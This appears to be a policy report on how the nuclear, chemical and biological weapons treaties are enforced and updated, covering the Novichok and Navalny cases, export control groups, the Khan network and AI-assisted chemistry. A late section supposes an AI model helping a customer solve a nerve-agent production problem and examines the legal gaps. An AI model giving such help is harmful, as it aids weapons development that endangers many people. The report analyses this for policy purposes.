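In March 2018 a Novichok nerve agent nearly killed Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in the English city of Salisbury, and his daughter Yulia. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the nerve agent. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, but the organisation did not say who had used it. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and a British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Vladimir Putin must have authorised the attack. Russia denies involvement and says it has had no chemical weapons since it finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017.

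The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived a Novichok poisoning in 2020. The following year, 45 states used Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention to ask Russia to explain it. Russia followed the procedure by replying within the deadline, but it replied with questions of its own and gave no information about the poisoning.

Navalny died in a Russian prison camp in February 2024. Two years later Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands announced that samples from his body contained a toxin found in South American frogs, and concluded that Russia had poisoned him. The Kremlin called the accusation baseless. The five governments reported their findings to the OPCW, though they could also have used the BWC, which covers toxins. On 6 July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories that it says helped develop the poisons used on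 Skripal and Navalny (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026)).

The evidence in these cases is uneven. Independent laboratories confirmed the Novichok, but the finding about Navalny's death came from the accusing governments' own analysis. Neither kind of test can show who gave an order, so outsiders have to infer that from intelligence, travel records and who else had both the poison and a motive. This evidence makes a strong case in Salisbury. In Navalny's death, the Russian state's complete control over him strengthens the case against it.

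Russia's alleged violations in Ukraine are on a larger scale. The United States concluded in May 2024 that Russian forces had used tear gas as a method of warfare, along with chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. Dutch and German intelligence services said in July 2025 that such use had become common. Russia denies this and accuses Ukraine of using chemical weapons. The OPCW confirmed tear gas in samples from Ukrainian trenches, but its experts were there to give technical help and had no mandate to identify who had used it.

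Russia has faced some consequences. Western countries expelled about 150 Russian diplomats after the Salisbury attack and have imposed several rounds of sanctions. In November 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the OPCW's Executive Council for the first time. But it still has a vote in the OPCW's conference and can veto Security Council action against it.

### The allegations against Sudan

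In May 2025 the United States announced that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024 in its war against the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group. The United States imposed sanctions in June. Sudan called the accusation baseless and set up its own committee to investigate.

The American government did not publish its evidence. Journalists at France 24 later examined videos of two incidents near an oil refinery north of Khartoum and traced a chlorine container to an Indian exporter, which said it had sold the chlorine for treating drinking water. Their findings make the allegation more credible, although videos cannot replace soil samples or medical examinations. Any CWC member could ask for a challenge inspection. The United States, which presumably has better information than most members, imposed sanctions without requesting one. This kept its sources secret but left other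 countries with little evidence to judge.

### Complaints about biological weapons

Members of the BWC have used its formal procedures against each other only twice. (The United States raised its suspicions about the Soviet programme in private talks and in public, but never lodged a complaint with the Security Council.)

In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of releasing *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages vegetables, from an aircraft. An American crop-spraying plane had crossed western Cuba in October 1996, and farmers later found an infestation. The United States replied that the pilot had only released smoke to show a Cuban airliner where the plane was. Members met in Geneva in August 1997 to discuss the complaint, and a group led by a British diplomat collected written opinions from a dozen governments. Most saw no link between the flight and the insects, which were already spreading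 in the Caribbean. The group reported in December that it could not reach a definite conclusion, partly because the subject was technically complex and too much time had passed.

Russia used the same procedure in 2022, after invading Ukraine. It alleged that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were working on biological weapons. The United States and Ukraine said the laboratories did public health work, and that the funding came from a programme originally set up to secure dangerous material left over from the Soviet Union. The members met in September and reached no agreement. Russia then made the first complaint to the Security Council in the treaty's history and proposed that the Council's members investigate. On 2 November, only China joined Russia in voting for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

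Three permanent members opposed the proposal, but it was seven votes short and would have failed even without a veto. Most governments evidently found Russia's evidence weak. But the laboratories' defenders had no inspection report to cite.

### How much allies mattered

| Accused state | Who established the facts | Penalties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | IAEA | UN sanctions, twice; military attacks | Unresolved |
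| Syria | UN and OPCW investigators | Loss of OPCW rights; national sanctions and air strikes | New government is cooperating |
| Russia | OPCW laboratories identified some agents; governments named Russia | National sanctions; lost its Council seat | Russia denies everything |
| Sudan | United States, without published evidence | American sanctions | Unresolved |
| United States (Cuba's complaint) | Nobody | None | No finding |
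| United States and Ukraine (Russia's complaint) | Nobody | None | No finding |

Whether a state was punished depended most on its allies. Russia and China voted for UN Security Council sanctions on Iran in December 2006, when it was further from a bomb than it was in June 2025. By 2026 both were backing Iran against the West, and the Council did nothing new. In 2011 the IAEA reported Syria to the Council over a suspected secret reactor that Israel had bombed in 2007. Russia and China had voted against reporting it, and the Council took no action.

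Allies were less able to prevent detection. Russia could use its veto to shut down the joint investigation in Syria, but it could not stop the OPCW's members from starting another by majority vote. However, bodies without a veto can usually impose only mild penalties. Governments would probably not have agreed to majority voting if the OPCW could impose an oil embargo.

Sudan does not fit this pattern well. No permanent member has had to veto a resolution to protect it, because nobody has put one to a vote. A government can escape punishment because it has powerful friends, or because other countries are not interested enough to pursue the case.

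Punishment has rarely reversed a violation quickly. Syria's turnaround came from a revolution, as Romania's had. After the communist dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fell, Romania's new government invited the IAEA in and revealed in 1992 that the old one had secretly separated a small amount of plutonium. In Libya, the ruler who had started the nuclear and chemical programmes, Muammar Gaddafi, gave them up himself in 2003, after years of sanctions and months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. The IAEA's Board reported Romania's case to the Security Council in 1992 and Libya's in 2004, both for information only, and praised Libya for cooperating.

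## How do supplier states control exports of nuclear, chemical and biological technology?

Supplier states agree on common lists of sensitive goods through two informal groups, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) for nuclear technology and the Australia Group for chemical and biological technology. Each state then decides under its own law whether to license a sale. Neither group can force a member to refuse a sale, and neither includes every country that makes the goods. The Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan exploited both weaknesses when he sold enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

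### Why exporters coordinate outside the treaties

Article III.2 of the NPT bans the supply of nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards apply to it. The same rule covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce plutonium and enriched uranium. The treaty does not define such equipment, so 15 supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to draw up a list, according to a history reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The list became known as the trigger list because exporting an item on it triggers safeguards. The group, called the Zangger Committee, now has 39 members, but its decisions have no status in international law.

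In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, without IAEA safeguards. Seven supplier states responded by forming the NSG, which first met in 1975. France was still outside the NPT, so a group limited to treaty members would have left out a major exporter. The NSG also went further than the treaty. Speaking for the group, Tropepi (2026) points out in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* that Article III.2 does not cover reactor designs or dual-use equipment.

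The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) published its first guidelines in 1978 but did not meet regularly until 1991, according to its *What are the NSG Guidelines?* The group added a list of dual-use goods in 1992, after inspectors found how much of Iraq's secret programme relied on imports.

The Australia Group began in 1985, when supplier states had no chemical weapons treaty to coordinate under. A UN investigation had looked into chemical attacks in the Iran-Iraq war, and it emerged that some of the ingredients and equipment came from Western countries, according to *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025). Later in the 1980s, a network of Western suppliers helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, and the scandal led to tighter controls. The group began covering biological weapons in 1991.

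Commercial rivalry is another reason to coordinate. If only one government refuses a sale, its exporter may lose the business to a foreign competitor, and the buyer still gets the goods.

### How the two groups compare

| | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Australia Group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 48 governments, including Russia and China | 42 states and the EU, without Russia or China |
| Control lists | Two: nuclear items and dual-use items | Five: chemical ingredients, chemical plant equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, plant pathogens |
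| Unlisted goods | Catch-all rule | Catch-all rule |
| Refused licences | Members notify each other | Members notify each other |
| Decisions | Consensus | Consensus |
| Legal force | None, except through national law | None, except through national law |
| Inspections the buyer must accept | IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material (India is exempt) | None |

A catch-all rule extends export controls to goods that are not on any control list. Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if its government warns that the item may be meant for a weapons programme. If the exporter already knows that the item is meant for such a programme, it must tell the government. The rule works only if someone knows or suspects what the buyer is doing.

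Denial notices are meant to stop buyers who are refused by one country from buying the same item in another. If one Australia Group member refuses to license a listed item, another member must consult it before approving essentially the same sale to the same buyer, but can still approve the sale. This "no undercut" policy does not cover refusals under catch-all rules, although members are supposed to exchange information about those too.

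Because both groups work by consensus, one member can block a change. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) reports that since 2022 NSG members have several times failed to agree even on a public statement after their annual meeting. The Australia Group, which Russia has never joined, agrees on changes to its lists more consistently, but Brockmann finds that it has had no major reform in ten years.

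The lack of legal force has mattered in practice. China joined the NSG in 2004 and later built more reactors in Pakistan, which does not meet the group's safeguards condition. China argued that an agreement made before it joined covered these reactors. Other members objected, but the group has no penalties.

### Safeguards as a condition of sale

Since 1992 the NSG's guidelines have required buyers without recognised nuclear-weapon status to accept comprehensive IAEA safeguards. The IAEA already has inspectors who work independently of the seller and check the fuel, so a country that exports a reactor does not have to monitor it for forty years itself. The conditions are stricter for enrichment and reprocessing, the most sensitive technology. According to *New Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines for the export of sensitive technologies* (2011), suppliers should sell it only to NPT members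 that are fully complying with the treaty.

The Australia Group cannot copy this. Biology has no inspectorate whose approval the group could require. The OPCW inspects chemical plants, but nearly every country has already joined the CWC, so requiring membership would exclude almost no one, and the treaty already bans exports of Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals to the few states outside it. OPCW inspectors also do not track individual pieces of imported equipment.

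Australia Group members therefore have to judge the buyer before the sale. Under the group's guidelines, they should consider whether the stated use makes sense, whether the buyer has diverted goods before and how well the buyer's country controls exports. They should also obtain assurances about resale. No independent body checks afterwards whether the buyer keeps its word.

### The Khan network and Libya

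Khan worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company, and took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. He used these designs, along with equipment from European companies, to build up Pakistan's enrichment programme. From the late 1980s, he and his associates sold the technology abroad.

Libya placed the largest known order, for a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, and also received documents on weapon design. The network's suppliers worked in countries including Switzerland, Turkey, South Africa and Malaysia, and much of the cargo passed through Dubai. In October 2003, American and British intelligence led to the interception of the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge parts from Malaysia to Libya. Two months later, Libya announced that it was giving up its weapons programmes. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. Pakistan's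 president pardoned him the next day, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him directly.

Export controls did badly in this case. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates were outside the NSG, but Switzerland, Turkey and South Africa were members by the time the network was supplying Libya. Intelligence agencies, not licensing officials, exposed the network.

The controls probably still had some effect. No company would openly sell Libya an enrichment plant, so the network had to piece one together from many suppliers, which took years and gave intelligence agencies more people to watch. Libya had not enriched any uranium when it gave up its weapons program. But its shortage of skilled engineers may explain that just as well, since Pakistan and Iran faced the same controls and managed to enrich uranium.

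### India's exemption

The 1992 safeguards condition barred NSG members from most nuclear trade with India, which has nuclear weapons and unsafeguarded plants. The United States wanted closer ties with India and agreed in 2005 to work towards civil nuclear trade. On 6 September 2008 the NSG's 45 members exempted India from the condition. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had resisted but gave way under heavy American pressure.

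In return, India promised to separate its civilian and military plants, accept an Additional Protocol and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests. It agreed to place 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards, and chose which ones. NSG members can sell only to the safeguarded part of its programme.

Supporters argued that the deal put more reactors under inspection and brought India's export rules into line with the NSG's. Critics said that imported fuel for India's civilian reactors would free its own scarce uranium for weapons, and that inspectors at the civilian sites could not prevent this. They also objected to rewarding the country whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation.

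The exemption secured some inspections but had a serious drawback, because other states learned that the NSG would waive its main condition for a country that was important enough. Pakistan has long complained of special treatment for India, as Maletta and colleagues note. The 2011 rule on enrichment and reprocessing still excludes India because it is not a member of the NPT. China's opposition is also enough to keep India out of the NSG, although Slovakia recently repeated its support for Indian membership, according to the India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

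The exemption also did not oblige any country to sell to India. Australia did not agree to supply uranium until July 2026. Dutta (2026), in *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years*, explains that exporting countries had long been cautious because India was outside the NPT.

### Do the groups break the promise of peaceful trade?

The treaties promise peaceful cooperation in broad terms. Article IV of the NPT, for example, commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for nuclear energy. Many developing countries argue that the supplier groups break these promises, and call the NSG a cartel. They want all states to negotiate any controls together.

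China has taken up this complaint at the UN, although it belongs to the NSG. The General Assembly adopted China's resolutions on peaceful uses of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024. No Australia Group member voted for any of them, but Kazakhstan, the only non-member that has formally pledged to follow the group's rules, voted for all three. Some of the suspicion of export controls comes from governments' growing use of them against economic rivals, most visibly on AI chips.

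Suppliers reply that the treaties also forbid helping anyone make banned weapons, so the right to trade cannot be unconditional. They also say controls make trade easier by reassuring sellers. In a 2002 statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the Australia Group said licensing lets legitimate trade grow "unhampered by proliferation fears".

The suppliers also say that they refuse very little. In a 2022 document cited by Maletta and colleagues, the NSG states that almost all refusals concerned countries with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes, but it does not publish figures that would let outsiders check this. The EU does publish some figures. In 2022 its members refused 813 licences for dual-use goods, worth 0.04% of all EU exports of goods. Because total exports include unrelated goods such as cars and cheese, this percentage is a poor measure of how often buyers of sensitive equipment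 are refused. It also leaves out companies that never applied because they expected a refusal.

Maletta and colleagues cite several studies of why countries succeed or fail in building nuclear power. These mostly stress domestic politics and economics and say little about export controls. This is fairly good evidence that the NSG has not kept poor countries from having electricity, but it does not apply to enrichment, which suppliers restrict on purpose.

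Importing countries have no vote on the export control lists and often cannot see why a supplier refused a sale. This is a stronger complaint than the charge that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is a cartel, because NSG members compete for sales and do not fix prices. A universal body would be fairer, but if it also needed consensus, it would probably agree on very little.

### Transfer controls in the BWC talks of 2026

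The same dispute has held up the talks on strengthening the BWC. Some importing countries want a way to challenge refused licences, while exporting countries insist on their sovereign right to decide. CBW Events described this group of issues, which also includes economic sanctions, as probably the most challenging in the talks.

Members discussed transfers on 18 August 2026 but came no closer to agreement. The chair asked Australia, Cuba and the Netherlands to look for a new text. India and Norway then led small-group talks on sanctions and trade restrictions. India was a natural choice because it is a leading developing country and has belonged to the Australia Group since 2018. India proposed wording taken largely from earlier BWC conferences and from the CWC.

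On the last day, members agreed on a paragraph about "restrictions and/or limitations" on transfers, after redrafting it to recall what earlier conferences had said. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that one of the paragraph's two sub-paragraphs was still open. Repeating the old language is a modest result, since members have disagreed for decades about what it requires.

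A right to challenge export refusals would be hard to put into practice even if exporters accepted it. Many refusals rest on secret intelligence about the buyer. The exporting government would have to share that intelligence with an international panel or risk losing the case.

### Resolution 1540

The supplier groups cover only their members, and the treaties mainly address states. The UN Security Council tried to fill both gaps with Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and less than three months after Khan's confession. The resolution requires every state to deny help to non-state actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to ban them from acquiring such weapons. States must also keep sensitive materials secure, police their borders and maintain "appropriate effective" controls on exports and on goods passing through their territory.

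The resolution binds all UN members without their consent, because the Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. This made it far quicker than a treaty. The vote was unanimous, but some governments objected that 15 states were making law for everyone else.

More than 180 states have sent the Council's 1540 Committee at least one report on what they have done. Fewer have actual controls. In 2015 the NSG's chair counted 79 UN members (41%) with nuclear control lists. The number has probably risen since, because the EU, the United States and others run programmes that help countries write export laws. Many of these countries copy the EU's list, which combines those of the Australia Group, the NSG and the other supplier groups, so rules that a few dozen states wrote have become a worldwide standard.

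But a law does not help much without trained officials to enforce it. The resolution does not prescribe a control list or define "appropriate effective", and the committee does not inspect countries or punish them for falling short. A small state with no weapons industry may see little reason to spend money on controls, although a smuggler might use its port because it lacks them.

### Designs, software and advice

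Export controls were designed for physical goods that cross a border. But designs and software can be sent by email, and an engineer can give advice over the phone, without customs officers seeing anything. Both groups' guidelines cover these intangible transfers, but SIPRI's *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-proliferation Efforts* (2018) warns that they are difficult to detect and monitor.

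Lists also suit equipment better than knowledge. An entry for a machine can specify a size or a temperature, and the experts can adjust it. In 2025, for instance, the NSG changed the temperature range that defines one type of controlled gas-expansion machine (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). No such measurement separates harmless advice from dangerous advice. The groups' rules also exempt basic scientific research and information that is already public. Without these exemptions, scientists might need a licence to publish or teach.

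List-based controls still have some effect on intangible transfers. They require a company to get a licence before it sends a controlled design to a foreign customer, and they let prosecutors charge an employee who sends one secretly. This is enough to make most companies and universities careful. Brockmann recommends more use of catch-all rules and direct contact with researchers and companies, who may notice an odd request long before officials do. These measures would do little to stop someone like Khan, who knew what the designs were for and wanted to sell them.

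A government can seize equipment but cannot recover every copy of a file. The United States shipped Libya's centrifuge parts to Tennessee in 2004. Investigators later found electronic copies of nuclear weapon designs on computers belonging to Khan's Swiss associates, and could not establish who else had the designs.

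## How do the treaties keep up with new science and technology?

The bans on chemical and biological weapons cover new agents automatically, because they apply to any agent that someone intends as a weapon. But inspectors rely on lists and methods that officials or member states have to update, and updates have taken between two and almost thirty years. None of the three treaties has a rule on AI models.

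### A ban that updates itself

Epibatidine, the frog toxin that five European governments say killed Alexei Navalny, shows how the general-purpose criterion can cover an unlisted poison without any treaty amendment. Chemists can also make it in a laboratory, so it was unclear whether it counted as a chemical or a biological weapon. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), delivered in March, then director-general Fernando Arias said that its origin was irrelevant and that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity is a chemical weapon. He added that the BWC could also apply.

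Epibatidine is not on the CWC's schedules, however, so although the ban covers it, routine declarations and inspections would probably never reveal it.

The gap is wider in biology. BWC review conferences have repeatedly confirmed that the ban covers artificially created or altered organisms. CBW Events records that in August 2026 the chair of the BWC talks pointed to reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. Turning such a virus into a weapon would already be illegal, but no inspectors would look for it.

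### How Novichok agents got onto the list

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in the last decades of the Cold War, and a Russian chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, helped reveal the programme in 1992. The agents were not on the CWC's schedules when it took effect in 1997. In the early 2010s, the OPCW's scientific advisers still said they had too little information to comment on whether the agents existed. The members added Novichok agents to the schedules only after the Salisbury poisonings of 2018.

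Most changes to the CWC's text require an amendment conference, where a single vote against is enough to block them. Article XV has a faster procedure for technical changes, including changes to the schedules:

1. A state submits a proposal, and the director-general has 60 days to evaluate it.
2. The Executive Council has 90 days from receiving the proposal to make a recommendation.
3. If the Council recommends the change and no state objects within another 90 days, it is approved.
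4. If a state objects, the conference of all parties decides.
5. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the director-general notifies the members.

Even without an objection, a proposal that used all the time allowed would take about a year:

**90 + 90 + 180 = 360 days**

On 16 October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention's list of controlled chemicals. The Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) reproduces the decisions that followed. The director-general finished his evaluation on the 59th day, and the Council recommended the change on the 90th. One state then objected, which sent the proposal to the conference of member states.

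Russia had meanwhile made its own proposal, which also met an objection. Russia revised the text after talks with the other three countries, and the conference adopted both proposals on 27 November 2019. They took effect on 7 June 2020. If no country had objected to the first proposal, it could have taken effect in about October 2019, so the dispute delayed it by about eight months. That short delay was worthwhile because it got Russia to support controls on agents that Britain accused it of using.

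These were the first chemicals members had added to the schedules. Novichok weapons had been illegal since 1997, but states now had to declare almost any production of the listed agents and accept inspections of the production sites. The members listed whole families because a chemist could evade a list of single compounds by slightly altering a molecule.

Even the new schedules were not broad enough. Navalny was first poisoned in August 2020, ten weeks after they took effect, and OPCW laboratories found a nerve agent that resembled the newly listed ones but was not on the list. It was still a chemical weapon under the general-purpose criterion.

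AI could make lists harder to maintain. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that software built to find medicines had, in under six hours, generated 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. Nobody made and tested these molecules, so the total is weak evidence of how many would work as weapons. But a procedure that took 20 months to list a few families of chemicals cannot keep up if it has to list every molecule such software generates.

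### The decision on drugs that act on the brain

In October 2002, Russian forces pumped an aerosol of powerful sedatives into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding hundreds of hostages. More than 100 hostages died, nearly all from the effects of the aerosol. The CWC allows toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control", and its members disagreed about whether this exemption covered drugs that act on the central nervous system.

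Australia and Switzerland were among the countries that campaigned for years to close this loophole. They argued that police cannot control how much of an aerosol each person inhales, so a dose that sedates one person may kill another. They also feared that states could develop new weapons while claiming they were for police work. On 1 December 2021 the conference voted 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, that using such drugs as aerosols is not a legitimate law enforcement purpose. The Trench's *OPCW* quotes a South Korean delegate who called such use "inconsistent with the law enforcement purposes" that the convention permits.

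Russia, China and Iran were among the opponents. They argued that the conference was in effect rewriting the treaty by majority vote and should have used the amendment procedure, under which any of them could have blocked the change. They also complained that important terms were undefined.

The procedural objection has some merit, because a state that voted against the decision can say it never accepted this reading of its obligations. But the conference has the power to decide questions about the convention, and "law enforcement" was vague enough to need interpreting. If members could clarify it only by unanimous agreement, the state that benefited most from the ambiguity could block any clarification. The decision is also narrow, since it does not cover other ways of giving people these drugs and does not restrict medical use.

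### The OPCW's scientists and AI

The OPCW gets advice on new technology from its Scientific Advisory Board. The board's 25 members serve as individuals rather than as government representatives (UNIDIR, 2026). They advise the director-general, but only the member states can turn their advice into rules.

The board has followed AI for more than a decade. In 2012 it noted the growth of chemical databases, in 2017 it discussed uses of AI at a workshop, and in 2018 it gave the subject a section in its report to the members. In January 2025 a temporary group of 15 experts from the board, universities and industry began a year-long study of AI.

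The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that AI is already speeding up the search for ways to make chemicals and the prediction of their properties, including toxicity. The same tools could reduce the time and expertise needed to design or modify a toxic chemical. The paper emphasises automated laboratories, which a customer may be able to operate from another country. If machines replace some of the skilled people a weapons programme would otherwise need, inspectors and intelligence agencies may lose some of the signs they look for.

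The experts also want the OPCW to use AI. Software could put old and new declarations into one searchable database and flag inconsistencies for staff to check. This seems a sensible place to start, because states' trade declarations often disagree. Other proposals include analysing sensor data, simulating chemical plants to train inspectors, and hiring data scientists.

To reduce misuse, the group recommends that the OPCW keep a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, with special attention to those that anyone can use without an identity check. OPCW staff would explain the risks to these companies and encourage them to add safeguards. The OPCW would also work with national authorities to identify warning signs of misuse. None of the 16 recommendations would change the schedules or impose a duty on AI developers, so the plan depends on companies cooperating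 voluntarily.

States have done little with the report so far. Eighteen delegations spoke about emerging technologies at the Executive Council's session in March 2026, but the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) does not record a decision. The European Union (2026) welcomed the findings and offered to keep funding such work. India (2026) only took note of the recommendations and asked for consultations, including on cost and how to preserve human oversight. States did not yet formally have a final report to act on, because the full board still had to adopt it and Arias had to endorse it. The OPCW's funding crisis later that year made it less likely that the organisation could hire the specialists it needed.

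### A scientific body for the BWC

The BWC has no equivalent of this board. The treaty's members have traditionally reviewed science at conferences held about every five years and at expert meetings in between. In 2022 they agreed to develop a permanent mechanism and asked the Working Group to design it.

Some states wanted a body open to every member, while others preferred a small committee of experts like the OPCW's. An open body gives poorer countries a say and makes it harder to dismiss the advice as the view of a few rich countries. But with 189 members, it could easily turn into another diplomatic negotiation. A committee of 25 could work faster, though at least 164 member states would have no national on it.

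The current draft combines the two. A Review Group open to all would choose topics and discuss findings, a smaller Reporting Committee would do much of the technical work, and temporary groups could study particular subjects. IAP, a network of science academies, had already tested a scientific advisory body in Trieste in February 2024, when 38 experts from 32 countries examined AI's effects on biosecurity. The test showed that such a varied group could discuss a difficult subject productively, but the experts did not need 189 governments to approve their conclusions.

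Progress was slow in early 2026. CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026) reports that in February Russia suggested members were only giving the draft a "first reading", a suggestion the chair firmly rejected. In August, delegates agreed that the Review Group would report to member states every year and give each review conference a five-year compilation. This settled a dispute between states that wanted timely annual reports and states that wanted only the review conference to consider the reports.

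Several questions were still open when the group's last session began on 7 December:

- Members had not settled whether the new bodies must decide everything by consensus.
- They disagreed about how to reflect geography and gender when choosing experts. The United States was the only delegation that did not join a proposed compromise.
- They had no answer to what should happen if an expert hid a conflict of interest.

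Whether reports require consensus matters most for the quality of the advice, because one government could remove an inconvenient finding if every sentence needed unanimous approval. Speakers at a UNIDIR event in August said that recording dissenting views in a report can be more useful than forcing agreement.

The scientific mechanism is also tied to a parallel mechanism for sharing peaceful technology, which many developing countries want at least as much. This gives both sides a reason to compromise, but a dispute over money or export controls could delay the scientific mechanism. The chair raised the possibility of letting the 2027 review conference put some decisions into effect immediately. Otherwise they might have to wait until 2032.

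### New enrichment methods and reactors

The IAEA can often adapt to new technology without changing a treaty, because comprehensive safeguards cover nuclear material however a state produces it. The agency still has to work out how to inspect each new kind of plant.

Gas centrifuges were an early test. European companies opened their first large centrifuge plants in the late 1970s. The owners worried that inspectors would see secret designs, while the IAEA needed to check that nobody had rearranged the machines to make highly enriched uranium. Six countries worked on the problem with the IAEA and Euratom from 1980 to 1983. They agreed that inspectors could make a limited number of short-notice visits to the halls where the centrifuges run.

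Laser enrichment could be harder to detect because a plant might be smaller. The Additional Protocol already requires states to report exports of specialised laser enrichment equipment. The IAEA's Board can also amend the protocol's equipment lists, and changes take effect after four months, but the Board has apparently never used this power since 1997.

A South Korean case shows that undeclared nuclear work can escape inspectors and that wider reporting can help reveal it. In 2000, scientists at a state laboratory used lasers to enrich uranium without telling the IAEA. They enriched only about 0.2 grams, and inspectors did not find it in their ordinary checks. South Korea disclosed the experiment in 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the protocol.

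New reactors create a different problem. Inspectors can count the fuel assemblies in a conventional reactor, but a pebble-bed reactor uses hundreds of thousands of fuel balls about the size of a tennis ball. Checking each one would be impractical. On the other hand, a ball in China's pebble-bed reactors starts with only about 7 grams of uranium, enriched to 8.5%. To obtain one significant quantity of low-enriched uranium (75 kg of uranium-235), someone would need about 126,000 fresh balls:

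**75,000 g ÷ (7 g × 0.085) ≈ 126,000**

Inspectors can therefore tolerate small counting errors if they watch the routes by which large numbers of balls could leave. Molten-salt reactors with liquid fuel are harder to inspect because they have no individual pieces of fuel to count. The IAEA would have to measure a radioactive liquid whose composition keeps changing, so it would face some of the same measurement errors as at a reprocessing plant.

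The NPT's members have been less active on AI. *Emerging Technologies and the NPT*, an article in Arms Control Today, concludes that the treaty's 2026 review conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, despite growing debate about the dangers. Even if members had accepted a paragraph on AI, it would probably have been lost, because the conference could not agree on a final document.

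### From a technical change to a rule

| Development | Starting point | Response | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novichok agents | Public reports, 1992 | On the schedules, 2020 | 28 |
| Novichok agents | Salisbury poisonings, 2018 | On the schedules, 2020 | 2 |
| Aerosolised sedatives | Moscow theatre siege, 2002 | CWC decision, 2021 | 19 |
| Large centrifuge plants | Late 1970s | Agreed inspection method, 1983 | About 6 |
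| Advances in biology | Decision to develop a BWC scientific mechanism, 2022 | 2027 at the earliest | At least 5 |
| AI in chemistry | Section in the OPCW board's report, 2018 | No binding rule by late 2026 | 8 so far |

The choice of starting point makes a large difference, as the two Novichok rows show. Members acted fairly quickly after someone used the agents in a European city, but they had ignored public warnings for decades. The theatre siege did not have the same effect, perhaps because the government responsible defended its actions and other states wanted to remain free to use similar chemicals. The centrifuge case went faster partly because only a few countries had the technology and all of them wanted to be able to sell its products.

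### Where AI advice falls outside the treaties

Suppose a company's AI model helps a customer solve a problem in making a nerve agent. The CWC requires its members to forbid people on their territory to do what the treaty forbids states to do, so the customer has broken the law in any country that has carried out this obligation. The company, however, is not a party to the treaty, and it has probably not committed a weapons offence unless it knew what the customer intended.

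The company's government has probably not broken the CWC either. The treaty forbids states to help anyone make chemical weapons, but licensing a general-purpose product does not normally count as help. The BWC gives governments a stronger reason to act, because Article IV requires them to "prohibit and prevent" the development of biological weapons on their territory. A government could cite this duty to justify safety rules for AI models. But the article does not mention software, and no BWC body can decide that a government has done too little.

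The NPT forbids members without nuclear weapons to seek or receive help in making them, so one of these governments would arguably violate the treaty by asking an AI model how to build a bomb. But the treaty explicitly forbids only the five nuclear powers to give such help, and it does not mention private companies.

Neither IAEA nor OPCW inspectors could examine the model in any of these cases. Export controls on technology may cover some of a model's answers, but they exempt public information and were not written for software that composes a new answer for each user.

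The treaties never regulated textbooks or private tutors either, and the ban on the weapon itself still applies however its maker learned to build it. But an AI model could give expert advice to many people at once, whereas textbooks can't answer follow-up questions, and tutors with the right experience are rare and may refuse or alert the police. Whether an AI model refuses or raises an alarm depends on its developer and on national law, not on any of the three treaties.

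## Did the treaties change what states did?

The NPT probably stopped some states from trying to build nuclear weapons, and the CWC probably got several states to give up chemical weapons sooner and more completely than they otherwise would have. The BWC's effect is much less clear. Nearly all members of the three treaties appear to have kept their promises, but that alone is weak evidence that the treaties changed their behavior, because a government that never wanted a weapon loses nothing by renouncing it.

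### Why a good record can mislead

Even if a treaty has no effect, its members can be far less likely than non-members to seek the weapon it bans. For example, of 100 states, 80 might have no interest in the weapon, while the other 20 will try to build it whatever they sign. If 75 of the uninterested states join but only five of the others do, then five of the 80 members will try to build the weapon, compared with 15 of the 20 non-members.

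| | States | Trying to build the weapon | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 80 | 5 | 6% |
| Outsiders | 20 | 15 | 75% |

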